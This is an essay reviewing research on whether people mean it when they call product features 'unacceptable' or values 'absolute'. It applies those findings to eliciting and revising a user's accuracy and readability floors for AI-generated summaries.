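Some market-research surveys ask people which features are "totally unacceptable" before asking about trade-offs. Green and Srinivasan review four studies that checked whether people meant it, and the results conflict.

Srinivasan asked 54 MBA students whether any feature of a job would make them reject an offer, no matter how good the offer was otherwise. Several months later, none of them had taken a job with a feature they had called totally unacceptable. In a study of coffee, brands that people had called totally unacceptable made up less than 1% of the total volume.

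Klein (1986) and Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988) found that a significant fraction of their respondents accepted some options with an unacceptable feature. These respondents treated the feature as a serious drawback that enough advantages could outweigh.

The wording may explain part of the difference. Srinivasan defined "unacceptable" in the question. Green and Srinivasan recommend doing this and then immediately asking whether the person would really never buy a product with the feature they rejected, however attractive the rest of it was. They also recommend showing people the full range of every feature beforehand. This advice is sensible, though Srinivasan is an author of both it and the job study.

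With 54 students and no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 5%. More importantly, the result doesn't show how many students had to turn down an otherwise better offer because it fell below their floor, and a floor is easy to keep when no such offer comes up.

Suppose one user rejects any summary with an accuracy below 5, and another deducts 2 points of readability for each point of accuracy below 5. Both choose B from summaries A, B and C. Their choices differ only if they are offered an option like D, with a readability of 10 and an accuracy of 4. The first user still chooses B, while the second scores D at 8 and B at 6 and chooses D. This is probably why Klein, and separately Green, Krieger and Bansal, could predict people's first choices about equally well whether they treated an unacceptable feature as fatal or just gave it the lowest value.

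In *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992) used a computer-based survey and gave each unacceptable level a low but finite value, instead of taking the answers literally and eliminating every option that had it. This predicted people's choices better than elimination did. It predicted no better than a model that ignored the question about unacceptable levels, but it needed about 30% fewer paired comparisons, which saved time.

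Weights often predict the choices of people who actually use cut-offs, but Green and Srinivasan report that the predictions may be poor when the qualities are negatively correlated across the options, so that an option good at one tends to be bad at another. They consider this less of a problem for products with many features, because the average correlation between t features can't be lower than −1/(t − 1), which is only −0.2 for six features. With two qualities the limit is −1, and the correlation between readability and accuracy across the user's summaries A, B and C is −0.94. Evidence that weights do well for products with six or more features is therefore of little use in judging how well they work for a choice between two conflicting qualities.

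### Values that people call absolute

Baron and Leshner studied *protected values*, which people say they would not give up for any benefit. That is a stronger claim than calling something "unacceptable". In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students, who called each one either never acceptable or acceptable for a great enough benefit. The students chose "never" in 57% of cases. The share ranged from 28% for eating tuna when fishing boats kill dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river.

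The interviewer then suggested that some of these might not be protected values, and asked the students to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable. The students thought of such a benefit in about 53% of the cases they had called absolute. But they changed their answer for only 23% of these counterexamples, withdrawing about 10% of their absolute answers overall.

Baron and Leshner conclude from the whole series of experiments that protected values are easily changed and open to challenge. This experiment alone supports a weaker conclusion, because people kept nine in ten of their absolute answers even though the interviewer had practically invited them to take them back. Oddly, in roughly two cases in five, people kept an answer after they had just named an exception to it. They seem to have used "never" as people do when stating a rule, without meaning that no exception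 could exist. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* similarly describes some protected values as exaggerated moral rules, perhaps because people fail to imagine exceptions.

A second experiment gave 50 people on the web a list of possible exceptions. In 38% of cases, they said they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. In 30% they would accept it to save a human life, and in only 11% for economic benefits. The 38% isn't comparable with the 57% because some of the situations were different and harsher, including dropping an atom bomb. But people clearly hold some values that hardly anything would outweigh, and many more that they would compromise only for something equally serious.

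People also said that the size of a violation made no difference, but they were less likely to call a value absolute when the violation was smaller or less probable. A user who says "never below 5" may be picturing a summary with a wrong dose, and may not mind a 4.9 or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 2. People who held two protected values tended to feel that conflicts between them didn't really occur. A user who sets floors of 8 on both readability and accuracy may likewise believe she can have both until she sees them conflict.

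Protected values are mostly about moral acts, such as cutting down a forest, and a minimum level of accuracy is about an outcome, so the comparison is loose. A more practical limit of all these studies is that the user with the summaries can't see how accurate a summary is, whereas a job applicant can see the salary in the offer. She may therefore accept many summaries that fall below her floor without deciding to.

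### What a broken floor shows

Suppose the user has set an accuracy floor of 5. The model shows her B and D side by side with their scores, and she chooses D, which has an accuracy of 4. There are at least four explanations, and each calls for a different response.

She may have misreported her floor, perhaps because she misunderstood the scale or asked for more than she needed, expecting to get less. If so, she would have given a different number in answer to a reworded question, before she saw any summaries. The provider should correct the floor and keep treating it as strict.

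She may have decided that 4 is good enough because she didn't know how readable a summary could be at 4 until she saw D. If she really has changed her mind, she will state 4 as her new floor and reject a summary at 3.5 that is just as readable.

She may have had a strong preference and worded it as a must-have. In that case, her choices depend on what she gets in return. She takes D when it is four points more readable than B, but would refuse it if the difference were only one point.

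A user who acts against a floor may still hold it. Baron and Leshner stress that people sometimes violate their values and then regret the action instead of revising the value. A tired user who takes the easy summary at midnight may be glad the next morning if the system doesn't offer it again. So a provider shouldn't lower floors automatically based on clicks.

A few more comparisons can narrow this down. Suppose she prefers D to B, but prefers B to A, whose readability is also 10 but whose accuracy is only 2. If she were using a weight λ on accuracy, choosing D would mean that 10 + 4λ is more than 6 + 5λ, so λ is below 4, and rejecting A would mean that λ is above 4/3. Any weight in that range favours C over B by a wide margin, so the provider can ask her to choose between those two. If she picks C, a weight fits her choices. If she picks B, no weight fits, but an elastic floor does. It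 subtracts between 4/3 and 4 points of readability for each point of accuracy below 5 and gives no credit for accuracy above 5, so she has a minimum in mind but will accept less for enough readability.

### Ask, show the price, let the user revise

The experiments separately support each step of a short procedure in which users state a minimum level, see what they would have to give up to get it, and can then change it. Participants planned production, weighed job offers or judged moral cases. None of them gave instructions to a language model.

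1. **Show the range.** The provider shows the user a few real summaries from across the front, such as A, B and C, before asking for any number. This follows Green and Srinivasan's advice, and avoids much of the guessing that seems to have troubled the reference-point users in Málaga.
2. **Ask for the floor and check that she means it.** "What is the lowest accuracy you would accept?" needs a follow-up such as "Would you reject a summary below that even if it were the clearest you had ever read?" A second follow-up should ask how often a miss would be tolerable, since an average floor, a 10% limit and a per-response floor lead to very different summaries.
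3. **Show the price.** The provider finds the best summary that meets her floor and the best ones for a slightly higher and a slightly lower floor.
4. **Let her revise or keep it.** If she changes the number, she sees the new price. If she keeps it, the provider enforces it.

With a floor of 6 on the quarter-circle front, readability is 8. The user would see that lowering the floor to 5 raises readability to about 8.7, and that raising it to 7 lowers readability to about 7.1. The multiplier gives roughly the same information, but the user will find two neighbouring summaries easier to judge than a number with such odd units.

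Neighbouring summaries are also safer when the front has gaps, because no single trade-off ratio describes the effect of moving the floor. With A, B and C and a floor of 5, lowering the floor to 4 gains her nothing, since B is still the answer. Lowering it to 2 gains her four points of readability, and raising it to 5.1 loses her two. A user who had asked for 5.1 because it sounded a little safer than 5 would want to know about that loss.

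This procedure reveals the user's approximate trade-off ratio without asking for it. Suppose she keeps an accuracy floor of 6 after seeing that raising it by a point would lower readability by about 0.9, and that lowering it by a point would raise readability by about 0.7. Her choice suggests that, at that level, she values a point of accuracy at around 0.7 to 0.9 points of readability. If she says she would keep the floor however much readability she lost, it is a must-have and the ratio is irrelevant.

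Afsar and colleagues' survey describes an experiment with 84 students in which the first solution people saw affected their final one. A provider that opened with a very readable but inaccurate summary might therefore end up with lower floors. One way to reduce this effect is to start from a poor summary and improve it on both qualities, as E-NAUTILUS does. E-NAUTILUS users also reported much less fatigue than users of the other methods, even though they spent longer on the task, about 16 minutes on average compared with about 14 for each of the others.

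According to the survey, people also stop revising surprisingly early in real applications. In Málaga, about 45% of the NIMBUS users and 36% of the reference-point users finished before the fourth round. A provider should plan for one or two revisions, which makes it more important that the first trade-off the user sees is realistic.

Showing a user what she gives up by keeping a floor can do harm if it pressures her. A user who needs the right dose shouldn't have to justify her floor every time she asks a question just because the summary could be more readable without it. Once she has seen the trade-off and kept the floor, the provider should bring it up again only if something has changed, for instance if a new model can meet the floor with much less loss of readability, or if the next paper makes the floor impossible to meet.
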